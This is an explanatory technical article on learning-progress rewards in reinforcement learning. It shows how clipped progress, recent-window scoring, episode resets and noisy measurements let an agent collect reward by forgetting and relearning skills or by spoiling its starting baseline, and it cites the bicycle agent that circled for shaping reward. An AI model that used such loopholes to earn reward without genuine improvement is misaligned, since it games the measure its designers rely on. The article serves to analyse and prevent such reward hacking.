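# How agents can earn learning-progress rewards by forgetting and relearning, and which ways of measuring progress prevent it

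## What a progress reward is and how it is computed

A progress reward is a reward that grows with how much an agent's model or skill has just improved. Researchers use such rewards mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent may be a simulated robot, a program that plays video games or a language model that uses tools. Its actions determine which experiences it learns from, and separate code computes the reward by comparing an earlier state of the learner with a later one.

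Most rewards are extrinsic, meaning that a designer gives them for results, such as scoring points in a game or reaching a door, rather than for learning. Extrinsic rewards work well when they are frequent. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the standard example of infrequent reward. The agent must cross rooms and pick up keys and torches, and it receives nothing until it finds an object or reaches an exit. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no feedback to learn from. Designers can add rewards for the steps in between, but this takes expert knowledge and often introduces mistakes. Another way to provide feedback is an intrinsic reward, such as a reward for learning. The training code computes it from the agent's own experience and usually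 adds it to the extrinsic reward with some weight.

### From error to improvement

The simplest reward of this kind is prediction error. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and it earns more reward the larger the prediction error. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such an agent in 1990. A large error was supposed to mark a place where the model still had something to learn. As the model learned, the error and the reward would shrink, and the agent would move on. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber called it optimistic to assume that the model would improve wherever its error was high.

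Noise breaks that assumption. If the agent's world contains a television showing random static, no model can predict the next frame, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching the screen. This is the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that where transitions are random, even a perfect model leaves the agent an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition (roughly, how unpredictable its outcome is), so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. In the paper's experiments, adding a TV that the agent could control to a maze slowed learning drastically.

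Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, changed the reward to the drop in the world model's expected error. A second network learns to estimate how large that error is likely to be in a given situation. After each observation both networks update, and the agent receives the estimate from before the update minus the estimate from after it. The agent now gets little reward for watching static, because the model's error on it is large but does not shrink. In a small artificial world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Because the experiment compared the method only with random exploration in a toy world, it shows little more than that directed exploration can beat undirected exploration.

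In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) describes an imaginary world of red boxes, each holding a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of white noise. An agent rewarded only for improving its predictions has to learn to open the next red box. Total darkness would earn it no more reward than white noise does, because its model would already predict the darkness perfectly and could not improve.

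Recent experiments support the claim that progress rewards resist noise, with some qualifications. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026), a scheduler chose among 32 families of grid puzzles, 8 of which were pure noise. Choosing evenly would devote 25% of the training to noise. The scheduler devoted 50.4% to noise when rewarded for prediction error and 21.9% when rewarded for progress on fixed test data. The gain in the model's final accuracy was much smaller, with 0.387 for the progress reward and 0.376 for choosing evenly.

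*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured how much of a simple driving problem's state space an agent visited, first without noise and then with an action that triggered noise. Coverage fell from 76.5% to 67.0% with the paper's progress reward, and from 90.9% to 12.8% with a reward for prediction error in a learned feature space. Without noise, four of the six rival methods covered more of the state space than the progress reward did, so its advantage in this test was robustness to noise.

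The 1991 change has lasted. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on agents built on large language models, lists a reward derived from the system's own improvement as one of four defining features of computational curiosity.

### Loss, code length and progress

Improvement can be measured with a loss, a number that grows as a model's predictions get worse. The most important loss here is log-loss. If the model gave probability *p* to what then happened, its log-loss is −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0 bits for an event the model gave probability 1, 1 bit for probability 1/2, and 5 bits for probability 1/32.

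Log-loss is also a code length. An ideal code gives an event of probability *p* a codeword of −log₂ *p* bits, so likelier events get shorter codewords. A model's total log-loss over a dataset is therefore the length of the data when compressed using that model. Schmidhuber also has a stricter measure, which adds the bits needed to write down the model. Without that addition, a model that simply stored the whole history would score very well.

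For example, a model might predict a fixed set of 100 observations. At first it gives each actual outcome a probability of 1/32, so its loss is 5 bits per observation and the compressed set takes 500 bits. After some training it gives each actual outcome a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits per observation and the compressed set takes 200 bits. The learning progress is 3 bits per observation, and the compression progress over the whole set is 300 bits.

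Learning progress can be a drop in any kind of prediction error or, for skills, a rise in success rate, say from 20% of attempts to 50%. Compression progress is the special case measured in bits. An agent can make compression progress by becoming better calibrated, even if it gets no more answers right. When Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranked first, its log-loss changed while its accuracy stayed the same.

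### The general form and the choices it leaves open

Nearly every progress reward discussed here fits one pattern:

progress = L(earlier model, data A) − L(later model, data B)

L is the average loss. In the example above, A and B are the same 100 observations, and the result is 5 − 2 = 3. Each part of the formula can vary.

Start with the sign. Suppose that the loss on the fixed set falls from 5 bits to 2 and later climbs back to 5. Designers have three common ways of scoring the two changes:

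| | Loss falls from 5 to 2 | Loss rises from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | +3 | −3 |
| Clipped progress | +3 | 0 |
| Absolute progress | +3 | +3 |

Schmidhuber's reward of 1991 was signed; the agent was to maximise a sum of future "positive or negative changes" in reliability, with later changes weighing less than earlier ones. Clipping sets the losses to zero. One motive for it is that a rise in loss need not mean that the model has unlearned anything: *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a signal based on change in loss turns negative during any such rise, when the loss may simply be an incomplete view of the model's state. Absolute progress rewards movement in either direction, which can be useful when a training procedure ought to notice a skill that is slipping and return to it. (A variant in Schmidhuber's 1991 paper also takes an absolute value, but of the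 change in the model's output. A model's answers can shift without its performance changing at all, so that is a different quantity.)

The reward also depends on the time between the two models. In the shortest version, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026) write out in *Curiosity-Critic*, the reward is the error on one transition just before a training step on it, minus the error on the same transition just after. This takes very little computation, but it depends on a single sample, so it is noisy. A longer gap averages out some of the noise but delays the reward, which makes it harder for the agent to work out which of its actions earned it. A long gap can also hide forgetting and relearning, because a skill that decays and recovers between the two measurements scores zero.

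Progress measures also differ in whether A and B are the same data. Same-data scoring tests both models on the same data, so any difference in loss comes from the model. Schmidhuber called for this in 2008, with the agent's whole history so far as the test data. Two-window scoring records the agent's errors as they occur and compares the average over one stretch of experience with the average over the next, so there is no need to keep an old copy of the model or run it again. However, the data change along with the model, and the resulting score can't distinguish the effects of the two.

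Hou and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They train an extra network to estimate the error the previous model would have made on the current observation, and they feed it a queue of recently recorded errors. They do this because a comparison based on one sampled model can be negative even when the new data were informative.

An agent's influence over its own score depends on which data are used to compute it. The scoring set can be the latest transition, a recent window of the agent's experience, its entire history, or a fixed collection that the agent cannot choose, change or inspect. The agent fills the recent window by acting, so it partly determines the data it is scored on. It has far less influence over a long history and none over the fixed collection. However, testing a model on its entire history takes more computation with every step. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2010 that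 his own implementations had looked at only parts of the history for this reason.

The last choice is how to use the progress score. Most of the designs above give it as a reward to the agent that acts. It can also steer a curriculum, a procedure that chooses which task the learner practises next. The learner itself may then receive only the ordinary reward for doing the task, in which case it gains nothing by failing on purpose. A flawed score is still a problem, however. Mittal and Gupta separate the score from the scheduler that acts on it and warn that a good scheduler with a bad score will exploit the score's flaws efficiently. The scheduler has fewer ways to do this than an acting agent, because it can only pick tasks, while the agent can also perform them badly.

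### Forgetting and the two exploits

Neural networks lose old abilities easily. A network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights, and an ordinary training step changes those weights to lower the loss on the current data, without doing anything to keep the loss on earlier data low. If the new data differ enough from the old, performance on the old data falls, sometimes most of the way back to where it started. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and mixing old examples into the training reduces it.

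An agent can cause such forgetting without access to its own weights, because its actions determine what data it receives and the data determine how the weights change. An agent that spends thousands of steps in one room of a maze may lose its ability to predict the other rooms. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the error reward and the one-step improvement reward score only the current transition, so neither gives the agent a reason to seek experience that maintains the rest of its model, and predictions it had already mastered can degrade. Their argument is about the form of the two rewards and applies whether or not an agent tries to forget.

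An agent can earn progress rewards without lasting improvement in two ways. The first is a forget-and-relearn cycle, in which the agent lets a skill decay, practises it again and collects the reward for the recovery. If the score does not subtract anything for the decay, the agent earns reward in every cycle but ends up no more capable than it was at the start. The second is moving to easier data, which requires no forgetting. If the score compares average error over two stretches of experience, an agent can leave a busy street for a blank wall, and the drop in error counts as learning although the model has not changed.

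The evidence that a reward gives agents an incentive to forget is very different from the evidence that agents learn to forget for the reward. An incentive is a property of the reward, so it can be established on paper by showing that some pattern of behaviour would earn more than genuine learning does. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the noisy TV in this sense, as an incentive towards a policy that collects reward by watching the screen. Mittal and Gupta's demonstration with clipped progress also shows an incentive. No agent discovered the cycle in their demonstration, because they moved a model back and forth between a better and a worse state themselves and added up the reward it would have earned.

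In an unplanned cycle, an agent's skills fall and recover during training, perhaps many times, as happened in one curriculum for agents playing Minecraft. No part of the system needs to have learned to cause this. Catastrophic forgetting and a shifting choice of tasks together are enough to produce the cycle.

An agent has learned to exploit a progress reward only if its behaviour changed because forgetting led to more reward. Cycles of forgetting and relearning in a training curve cannot establish this, since they can arise without that incentive. An experimenter would have to train the same agent with and without the reward for relearning, and find that with the reward it neglects its skills more often, or at times when relearning them would earn more reward.

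## Why clipped progress pays for forgetting and relearning

Suppose a model has only two states and is scored on a fixed scoring set. Its loss is 2 bits per observation in the good state, *a*, and 5 bits in the bad state, *b*, so the difference, *d*, is 3 bits. The model starts in *b* and alternates between the two.

Each round trip earns the agent *d* under clipped progress and nothing under signed progress, which charges for the return to *b*. After ten round trips the model is as bad as it was at the start. The agent's signed total is 0, and its clipped total is 30 bits per observation. (Absolute progress would give it 60.)

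Mittal and Gupta prove the general result that, over any even number of steps, the signed total is zero while the clipped total grows in proportion to the number of steps. An agent that keeps forgetting and relearning can therefore earn clipped progress without limit. An agent whose model only ever improves has a limit, because log-loss cannot fall below zero. If its loss starts at 5 bits, it can earn at most 5 bits per observation, however long it trains.

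The size of the overpayment is easy to calculate. Clipping replaces the negative terms in the sum with zeros and leaves the rest alone, so

clipped total = net improvement + total forgetting

where total forgetting is the sum of all the rises in loss along the way. Forgetting alone earns nothing, since it lowers the net improvement by as much as it adds to the other term. The profit comes when the model relearns what it lost, because the net improvement recovers and the forgetting term stays where it was.

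Whether an agent earns more by forgetting and relearning depends on what else it could learn. Suppose that an old skill worth 3 bits takes 100 steps to decay and 100 steps to relearn, while a new skill worth 3 bits takes 1,000 steps to learn. In 1,000 steps, the agent can earn 3 bits by learning the new skill or 15 bits by forgetting and relearning the old one five times. The incentive to cycle is probably strongest late in training, when only hard material is left.

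The agent may not have to set aside time for forgetting. If practising either of two skills erodes the other, an agent that alternates between them is always relearning one while the other decays. Clipping each skill's progress separately and then adding the scores rewards this agent continuously. If the designer instead averages the two losses and then clips progress on the average, equal gains and losses cancel within each step and the agent earns nothing. Averaging does not help with the two-state cycle above, because there the loss rises and falls across the whole scoring set at once.

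### Why signed progress cancels

Write E(t) for the loss on the scoring set after step t. Signed progress at step t is E(t−1) − E(t). Over three steps the total is

[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + [E(2) − E(3)] = E(0) − E(3)

E(1) and E(2) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they drop out. The same thing happens for any number of steps. If the total after T steps is E(0) − E(T), then adding the next term, E(T) − E(T+1), gives E(0) − E(T+1). By induction,

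sum of E(t−1) − E(t), for t from 1 to T = E(0) − E(T)

The rewards telescope, so an agent earns 3 bits when its model goes from 5 bits to 2, whether the model gets there directly or goes back to 5 and down to 2 again.

Mittal and Gupta present the identity as their first theorem and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The algebra is simple, but it requires every E to be the loss on the same scoring set, since otherwise the two copies of E(1) are different numbers and do not cancel. The sum must also keep its negative terms. The total has a ceiling only if the loss has a lower limit. The identity is exact for the loss that the designer measures, but a finite scoring set adds some sampling error, which the preprint bounds separately.

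### What discounting changes

Reinforcement learning agents usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives n steps later by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. Mittal and Gupta use undiscounted sums, so the discounted version below is a new derivation, not a result from their paper.

In the discounted total, the reward at step t has weight γ^(t−1). The loss E(t) still appears twice, with a minus sign in the reward for step t and a plus sign in the reward for the step after. The two weights are now γ^(t−1) and γ^t, so a little of the loss remains:

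discounted signed total = E(0) − (1−γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) · E(t)

with the sum running over all steps from t = 1 onwards. The weights (1−γ)·γ^(t−1) add up to 1. The agent therefore earns the starting loss minus a weighted average of all later losses, in which early steps weigh most. It does best by learning as early as possible and then keeping the skill.

Applied to the two-state model, this gives exact values. The model starts in *b*, moves to *a* on the first step, and then switches every k steps. Under signed progress the agent earns d, then loses γ^k·d, then earns γ^(2k)·d, and so on, which adds up to d/(1+γ^k). Clipping removes the losses, and the remaining terms add up to d/(1−γ^(2k)). An agent that learns once and keeps the skill earns d under either rule. For γ = 0.99:

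| Steps between switches (k) | Learn once and keep the skill | Cycle, signed | Cycle, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 0.50d | 50.25d |
| 10 | d | 0.53d | 5.49d |
| 100 | d | 0.73d | 1.15d |

Cycling between forgetting and relearning is always worth more than keeping the skill when progress is clipped, and always worth less when it is signed. With clipping, the extra reward depends on how fast the cycle is compared with the agent's horizon, which is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 here. This agent gains almost nothing extra if the network takes thousands of steps to forget. An agent with a longer horizon gains more, and with γ = 0.999 the 100-step cycle is worth 5.51d.

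Discounting signed progress can discourage useful learning, because learning something new can disrupt a model for a while before it helps. Suppose that loss rises by 1 bit at once and falls by 3 bits 110 steps later, for a lasting gain of 2 bits. With γ = 0.99, the later reward counts for slightly less than 1 bit, so the agent does better by avoiding the change. Clipping removes the initial penalty, so the agent would accept the change. This is a valid argument for clipping, as is the point in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* that a rise in loss is not always forgetting. A longer horizon addresses the same problem without rewarding forgetting and relearning.

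### The clipping test

In their preprint of June 2026, Mittal and Gupta ran their hand-switched demonstration of the cycle with 20 random seeds. The signed total was −0.072 ± 0.042, where the ± is one standard deviation across seeds. This equals the change between the first and last measurements, as it must, and it means that on average the model finished slightly worse than it began. The clipped total was 1.417 ± 0.088. (The paper's losses use natural logarithms; in bits, the clipped total is about 2.04.)

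The clipped total exceeded the signed total by 1.490 on average and was higher in all 20 seeds. The excess equals the total forgetting, so it is positive in any run with at least one setback, and the consistency across seeds adds little. The size of the excess depends on how far apart the states are and how many times the model switches between them. The test confirms the arithmetic on a working model and gives an example of the amounts involved.

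### Clipping also pays for noise

An agent can collect clipped progress without forgetting anything if the measurements are noisy. Suppose that the model does not change at all and the designer compares its average loss over one window of L readings with its average over the next. If the readings are independent and have standard deviation σ, each average has standard deviation σ/√L, and the difference between the two has standard deviation σ·√(2/L). The difference is positive half the time and negative half the time, so signed progress averages zero. Clipping keeps the positive half. For Gaussian noise the average of what remains is

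average clipped progress per comparison = σ/√(πL)

With σ = 1 and L = 100, the agent earns an average of 0.056 per comparison without learning anything, or about 56 after 1,000 comparisons. Signed progress over the same back-to-back windows adds up to the first average minus the last, because the averages in between cancel. That difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, however many comparisons there are.

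Noise of this size can make real learning very hard for an agent to detect from its reward. If the model's loss falls by 0.01 per window, the agent's average clipped reward is 0.062, compared with 0.056 when the model is learning nothing. With one comparison per window, making the windows 100 times longer cuts the reward per step that comes from noise by a factor of 1,000, but the agent has to wait longer for each reward.

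The formula also contains σ, so an agent can earn more by going where its loss fluctuates more. This brings back a version of the noisy-TV problem, which learning progress was meant to avoid. Imagine a light that flashes at random on one step in ten. A perfect model gives a flash probability 0.1, so its log-loss is 3.32 bits when the light flashes and 0.15 bits when it does not. The standard deviation is about 0.95 bits, and with windows of 100 readings an agent watching the light earns about 0.054 bits per comparison indefinitely. (A fair coin would earn it nothing, because a perfect model's loss on a fair coin is exactly 1 bit every time.)

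Same-data scoring removes this source of reward, since an unchanged model has the same loss on the same data. But the agent can still earn reward from a network that has stopped improving. Ordinary training steps keep shifting the network's weights slightly, so its loss on the scoring set fluctuates, and clipped progress rewards the agent for each decrease.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers of ordinary rewards met the same problem in the 1990s when they used reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to a task to guide the agent towards its goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a particular place.

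The bicycle was a computer simulation. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing task in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article in Danish. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast these were changing. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also lean its body. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average it needed about 500 attempts to learn to stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

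In their first experiments on guiding a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their explanation that the reward function had encouraged this. If the goal lies outside the circle, each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to it and then takes it the same distance away. The agent collects a reward on the way in and loses none on the way out. Clipped progress would reward it in the same way if the distance to the goal were a loss.

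Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. The agent receives 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. The agent now gains 2 when it steps forward and loses 1 when it steps back, so it gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can gain more by repeating these two moves than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the agent loses 2 on each pair of moves, just as it did before the designer added anything.

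Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a reward of

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Ng and his co-authors proved that the policies that are best with this added reward are exactly the ones that are best without it. They also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the task. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

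The rule works because the discounted sum telescopes. The potential of every state after the first appears twice, with equal weights and opposite signs, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(start) remains. As Klassen notes, this remainder is the same for every policy, including bad ones, so shaping does not change how any two policies compare.

Signed progress has nearly the same form. If the state includes the model's weights and the potential is −E, so that a lower loss means a higher potential, then the shaping reward for a step without discounting is E(t−1) − E(t), which is signed progress. With discounting, the shaping reward is E(t−1) − γ·E(t). The discounted sum of these rewards is E(0) whether or not the model improves, as long as its loss stays bounded, so an agent with no other reward would have no incentive to learn.

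Ordinary signed progress leaves out the γ, which amounts to a penalty of (1−γ)·E(t) on every step. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.05 bits per step while the model's loss is 5 bits, and 0.02 bits per step once the loss is 2 bits. This penalty makes it worthwhile to learn early and keep the skill. It also means that the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that a task's best policy stays the best when discounted signed progress is added to the reward. An agent with a separate task may give up some task reward to lower its model's loss, which is often what the designer of a progress reward wants.

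In the bicycle example, unlike in Mittal and Gupta's test, the agent found the loop itself during training because the reward encouraged it. This makes it more plausible that agents would exploit clipped progress too. But the agent on the bicycle steers directly and collects its reward within a single lap. An agent that cycles through forgetting can influence its model only through the data it gathers, and the reward may come thousands of steps after the actions that caused the forgetting. So the bicycle example shows that learners find short loops of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that they would find a long one that depends on forgetting and relearning.

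### What signing leaves open

When progress is signed and measured on a fixed scoring set, an agent gains no net reward from a cycle of forgetting and relearning that begins and ends while it is accumulating reward. However, its total reward is E(0) − E(T), so it can still gain by raising E(0) or lowering E(T).

Nothing that happens after step T affects the total, so an agent can practise hard before the last measurement, collect the full reward and then lose the skill without penalty. This matters most when designers split training into episodes and the agent maximises its reward within each one. If the model carries over from episode to episode but the scoring starts afresh, the agent loses no reward when a skill decays between episodes, and it earns d each time it relearns the skill. It can therefore keep earning reward by forgetting and relearning, even though the score is signed.

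The designer could instead compare the first measurement of each episode with the last measurement of the previous one. The decay between episodes would then reduce the agent's reward, and the running total would again equal the net improvement. But the penalty would come in the later episode, so an agent that maximises each episode's reward separately would still have no reason, during the earlier episode, to prevent the decay.

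Discounting has a similar effect within one long run. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for forgetting shrinks to 37% of its full size if the forgetting happens 100 steps from now, and to 0.7% if it happens 500 steps from now. In the two-state example, an agent that switches every 500 steps earns 0.99d under signed progress, which is less than 1% below what it would earn by keeping the skill. Even a small reward for some other activity that causes the forgetting would outweigh this loss.

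An agent can also raise its total by making E(0) worse. Suppose scoring begins after a warm-up period in which the agent's actions determine what the model trains on. If the agent lets the loss rise from 2 bits to 5 before the first measurement, it can earn 3 bits afterwards by bringing the loss back to 2. The same is true of shaping. By Klassen's identity, shaping changes the value of each starting state by −Φ(start), which is E(0) when the potential is −E. This doesn't affect the agent's choices once it has started, but it gives an agent that can influence its starting point an incentive to start with a high error.

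The agent can gain from this trick only once, because the total contains only one starting loss. The gain also cannot exceed the range of the loss, and in Mittal and Gupta's experiments a cap on the loss would limit the gain to about 4.6 in the paper's units. The agent has a reason to try the trick only if, during the warm-up, it is already maximising rewards that come after the warm-up. If the scoring restarts often, though, each restart creates a new baseline for the agent to spoil, so it can make the gain repeatedly. A designer can avoid this by measuring the baseline before the agent's actions can affect the model and then never resetting it.

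## Why signed progress on a recent window still leaves forgetting uncharged

Under signed progress, the penalty for forgetting cancels the reward for relearning only if the model is always scored on the same data. Many designers instead score the model on the agent's recent experience, often because an agent in an unknown world starts without data that could serve as a fixed test. The agent then loses reward only when the model gets worse at what the agent is currently doing, so there is no penalty for forgetting something the agent has stopped doing.

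### Two skills that take turns

Suppose an agent has two skills, A and B, with a starting loss of 1.0 on A and 0.2 on B. The agent practises A for k steps, which lowers its loss on A to 0.2, but it forgets B over the same steps and its loss on B rises to 1.0. It then practises B for k steps, and both losses return to their starting values.

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Progress on the practised skill | Progress on both skills |
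|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.2 | | |
| After practising A | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| After practising B | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| After practising A again | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0 |

If the designer scores only the skill that the agent is practising, the agent earns 0.8 in every phase. After ten phases it has earned 8.0, although its two losses still add up to 1.2, as they did at the start. The score is signed and compares both versions of the model on the same data, but it never includes the decay, because each skill decays only while the agent is practising the other. If the designer scores both skills in every phase, the 0.8 gained on one cancels the 0.8 lost on the other.

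This example and the formulas derived from it below are new. The nearest published precedent is a proposition by Mittal and Gupta about a linear prediction problem with two coordinates. Their fixed test depends only on coordinate 1, and the agent's own data depend only on coordinate 2. A policy that improves coordinate 2 while degrading coordinate 1 earns progress at every step, yet the test loss does not improve. The agent never goes back to coordinate 1, so if the loss has a lower limit, the agent's reward runs out when it has learned all it can about coordinate 2. An agent that keeps switching can earn reward indefinitely.

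### The reward when the data change

Write L(P, θ) for the average loss of model θ on data P. At step t the agent's data are P(t), and training changes the model from θ(t−1) to θ(t). Signed progress with same-data scoring is

r(t) = L(P(t), θ(t−1)) − L(P(t), θ(t))

Over two steps the total is

L(P(1), θ(0)) − L(P(1), θ(1)) + L(P(2), θ(1)) − L(P(2), θ(2))

With fixed data the two middle terms would cancel, and the sum would telescope. Here they contain the same model but different data, so their difference remains. For T steps,

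total = L(P(1), θ(0)) − L(P(T), θ(T)) + Σ [L(P(t+1), θ(t)) − L(P(t), θ(t))]

with the sum running from t = 1 to T−1. The total is the first loss minus the last loss, plus a term for every change of data. That term is the current model's loss on the next data minus its loss on the present data, and it is positive when the agent moves to data that its model predicts less well. In the first two phases of the example, counting each phase as one step, the total is 1.0 − 0.2 + (1.0 − 0.2) = 1.6.

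The agent collects the extra term gradually, as it learns the new data, rather than when it moves. Suppose the agent practises A, earns 0.8, and then turns to random static on which its loss is always 5. The move adds 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 to the total, but the last loss is now 5 instead of 0.2, which subtracts the same amount. The agent keeps its 0.8 and earns nothing from the static, so scoring on recent data preserves the resistance to noise that makes progress rewards attractive.

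The model may predict the next data badly because the agent has never seen them, or because the model learned them once and then forgot them. In the first case, the reward encourages exploration, as the designer intended. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) defines forgetting as the number of extra bits that the newer model needs to encode the same data, or zero if it needs no more than the older one. When the agent returns to A, its loss on A is higher than when it left by exactly this amount. The reward for relearning depends only on how badly the model predicts A now, so it is the same as for learning something new.

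When the skills are separate and the designer scores each one only during practice, the identity takes a simpler form. The net improvement in a skill is its progress during practice minus its decay during absence. Adding this up over all skills and rearranging gives

total reward = net improvement + forgetting during absence

Clipped progress exceeds the agent's true improvement by the total of all forgetting, whereas this reward exceeds it only by the forgetting outside the scoring set. This excess can also be negative. If practising A also improves B, the agent earns less than its true improvement because the reward doesn't count the improvement in B.

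To measure how much models forget about data they no longer see, He and Lin showed them images of handwritten digits one class at a time, first only zeros, then only ones, and so on. A model that trained only on the current digit forgot the most of the models they compared, while models that trained on all the images seen so far forgot almost nothing.

### How long would the window have to be?

A designer could try to catch the decay of B by scoring the model on more of the agent's past. Suppose the scoring set is the last W steps of practice, and learning and decay each happen at a constant rate within a phase. Every step then lowers the loss on the practised skill by 0.8/k and raises the loss on the other skill by the same amount.

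Just after the agent switches from B to A, the window contains only data from B. Over the next W steps, data from A gradually replace them. On average the window is half A and half B during this time, so the gains and losses cancel. For the remaining k − W steps the window contains only A, and the agent earns 0.8/k per step. Its gain per phase, for a window no longer than the phase, is therefore

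0.8 · (1 − W/k)

(This treats steps as very small. If the window includes the current step, the exact formula has W − 1 in place of W, which gives the full 0.8 when W = 1.)

A longer window can include more than one phase. Let x be the part of the window that remains after subtracting as many whole phases as fit into it. The gain per phase then has size 0.8 · x(k−x)/(kW). It is negative when W lies between k and 2k, positive between 2k and 3k, and so on in turn. For phases of 1,000 steps:

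| Window (steps) | Gain per phase |
|---|---|
| 100 | +0.72 |
| 500 | +0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,500 | −0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,500 | +0.08 |
| 3,500 | −0.06 |

With a window of 1,500 steps, the skill the agent has just dropped takes up more of the window, on average, than the skill it is practising, so the decay outweighs the learning. With 2,500 steps, the reverse is true. The remainder is never larger than 0.2 · k/W, so the agent can gain or lose little when the window is many times longer than the cycle.

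But the designer has to choose W in advance, and the agent can then choose k. With a window of 1,000 steps, an agent that uses phases of 10,000 steps earns 0.72 per phase. Very long phases earn little per step, though, and the agent earns the most per step at k = 2W, where it gets 0.4 per phase, or 0.2/W per step. Doubling the window therefore halves the rate at which the agent can earn reward by cycling, but no fixed window reduces it to zero.

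This result assumes that learning and decay take the whole phase, however long it is. In a real network, they may instead take a fixed number of steps, m. If the window is longer than m, simple alternation loses reward overall, because B decays while its data still fill most of the window. With m = 100, a window of 1,000 steps and phases at least that long, the agent loses 0.72 per phase.

Even then the agent can gain reward by waiting. After practising A, it can spend 1,000 steps on a mastered activity that does not disturb A. Once the data from A have left the window, it can switch to another mastered activity that erodes A, and the decay does not reduce its reward. Relearning A then earns 0.8 · m/(2W) = 0.04, which is small because A fills only a tenth of the window by the time the agent has relearned it. The agent can repeat this cycle indefinitely. An agent that can choose its cycle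 length can therefore exploit any fixed recent window, although a long window makes the cycle slower, less rewarding and probably much harder to discover by trial and error.

### Methods that score the current transition

The shortest possible window contains only what the agent has just observed. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) start from an ideal reward, the drop in loss on a validation set that represents everything the model should learn. Computing this at every step takes too much computation when the set is large and varied, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such set before it explores. They therefore consider replacing the validation set with the agent's history, and then the history with the current sample, which gives the shortest window.

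Kim and colleagues state that replacing the history with a single sample requires assuming that training on the sample affects the validation loss only through the loss on that sample. The two-skill example violates this assumption because training on A raises the loss on B.

Kim and colleagues' own method, γ-progress, addressed a different problem, how to choose the older model. A model only one update old is often too similar to the current one to give a useful signal. Using a much older model means storing every version in between, and they found it impractical to store more than three. Instead, they kept one old model whose weights are a moving average of earlier weights. After every update, its new weights are 0.9995 times its previous weights plus 0.0005 times the current model's. (This γ of 0.9995 is unrelated to the discount factor.) The average reaches back about 2,000 updates, or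 8,000 steps of the agent's experience.

Kim and colleagues tested this agent in a simulated room. The agent stood in the centre and could only turn, so it saw at most one of the four corners at a time. In a mixed version, one corner held a motionless object, one held an object moving back and forth, one held an object moving at random, and one showed an "animate" behaviour such as chasing or peekaboo. In a noisy version, three corners held objects moving at random and the fourth showed an animate behaviour.

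The experiments measured final performance as the inverse of the model's final loss, relative to an agent that turned at random. With γ-progress, the average ratio was 7.8 in the mixed room and 13.8 in the noisy one. Comparing the model with its version one update earlier gave 2.2 and 2.5, and rewarding prediction error gave about 0.6 in both. The γ-progress averages have large standard errors (3.6 and 5.3), and the paper's performance plots use the best five of ten runs. The pattern of failures is clearer. Agents using γ-progress neither fixated on noise nor became indifferent, while agents rewarded for prediction error fixated on noise with all eight animate behaviours and agents using the one-update comparison were indifferent in seven of the eight cases.

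Kim and colleagues did not test forgetting, and their design made it unlikely. The world model had a separate network for each group of interacting objects, so training on one group could overwrite little of what the model had learned about another. The model also trained on a buffer of up to 200,000 past transitions, so it kept learning from data on corners that the agent had stopped watching.

With one shared network and no buffer, the moving average would offer only limited protection. If the agent returns to A soon after forgetting it, the averaged model may still predict A better than the current one does, so the first rewards are negative. As a rough guide, suppose the averaged model's loss is the average of the earlier models' losses, and the agent forgets A completely as soon as it leaves. The reward for the first step back is then −0.29 after an absence of 2,000 updates and −0.005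 after 10,000. After a long enough absence, neither model predicts A well, and the agent earns reward for relearning it from the start.

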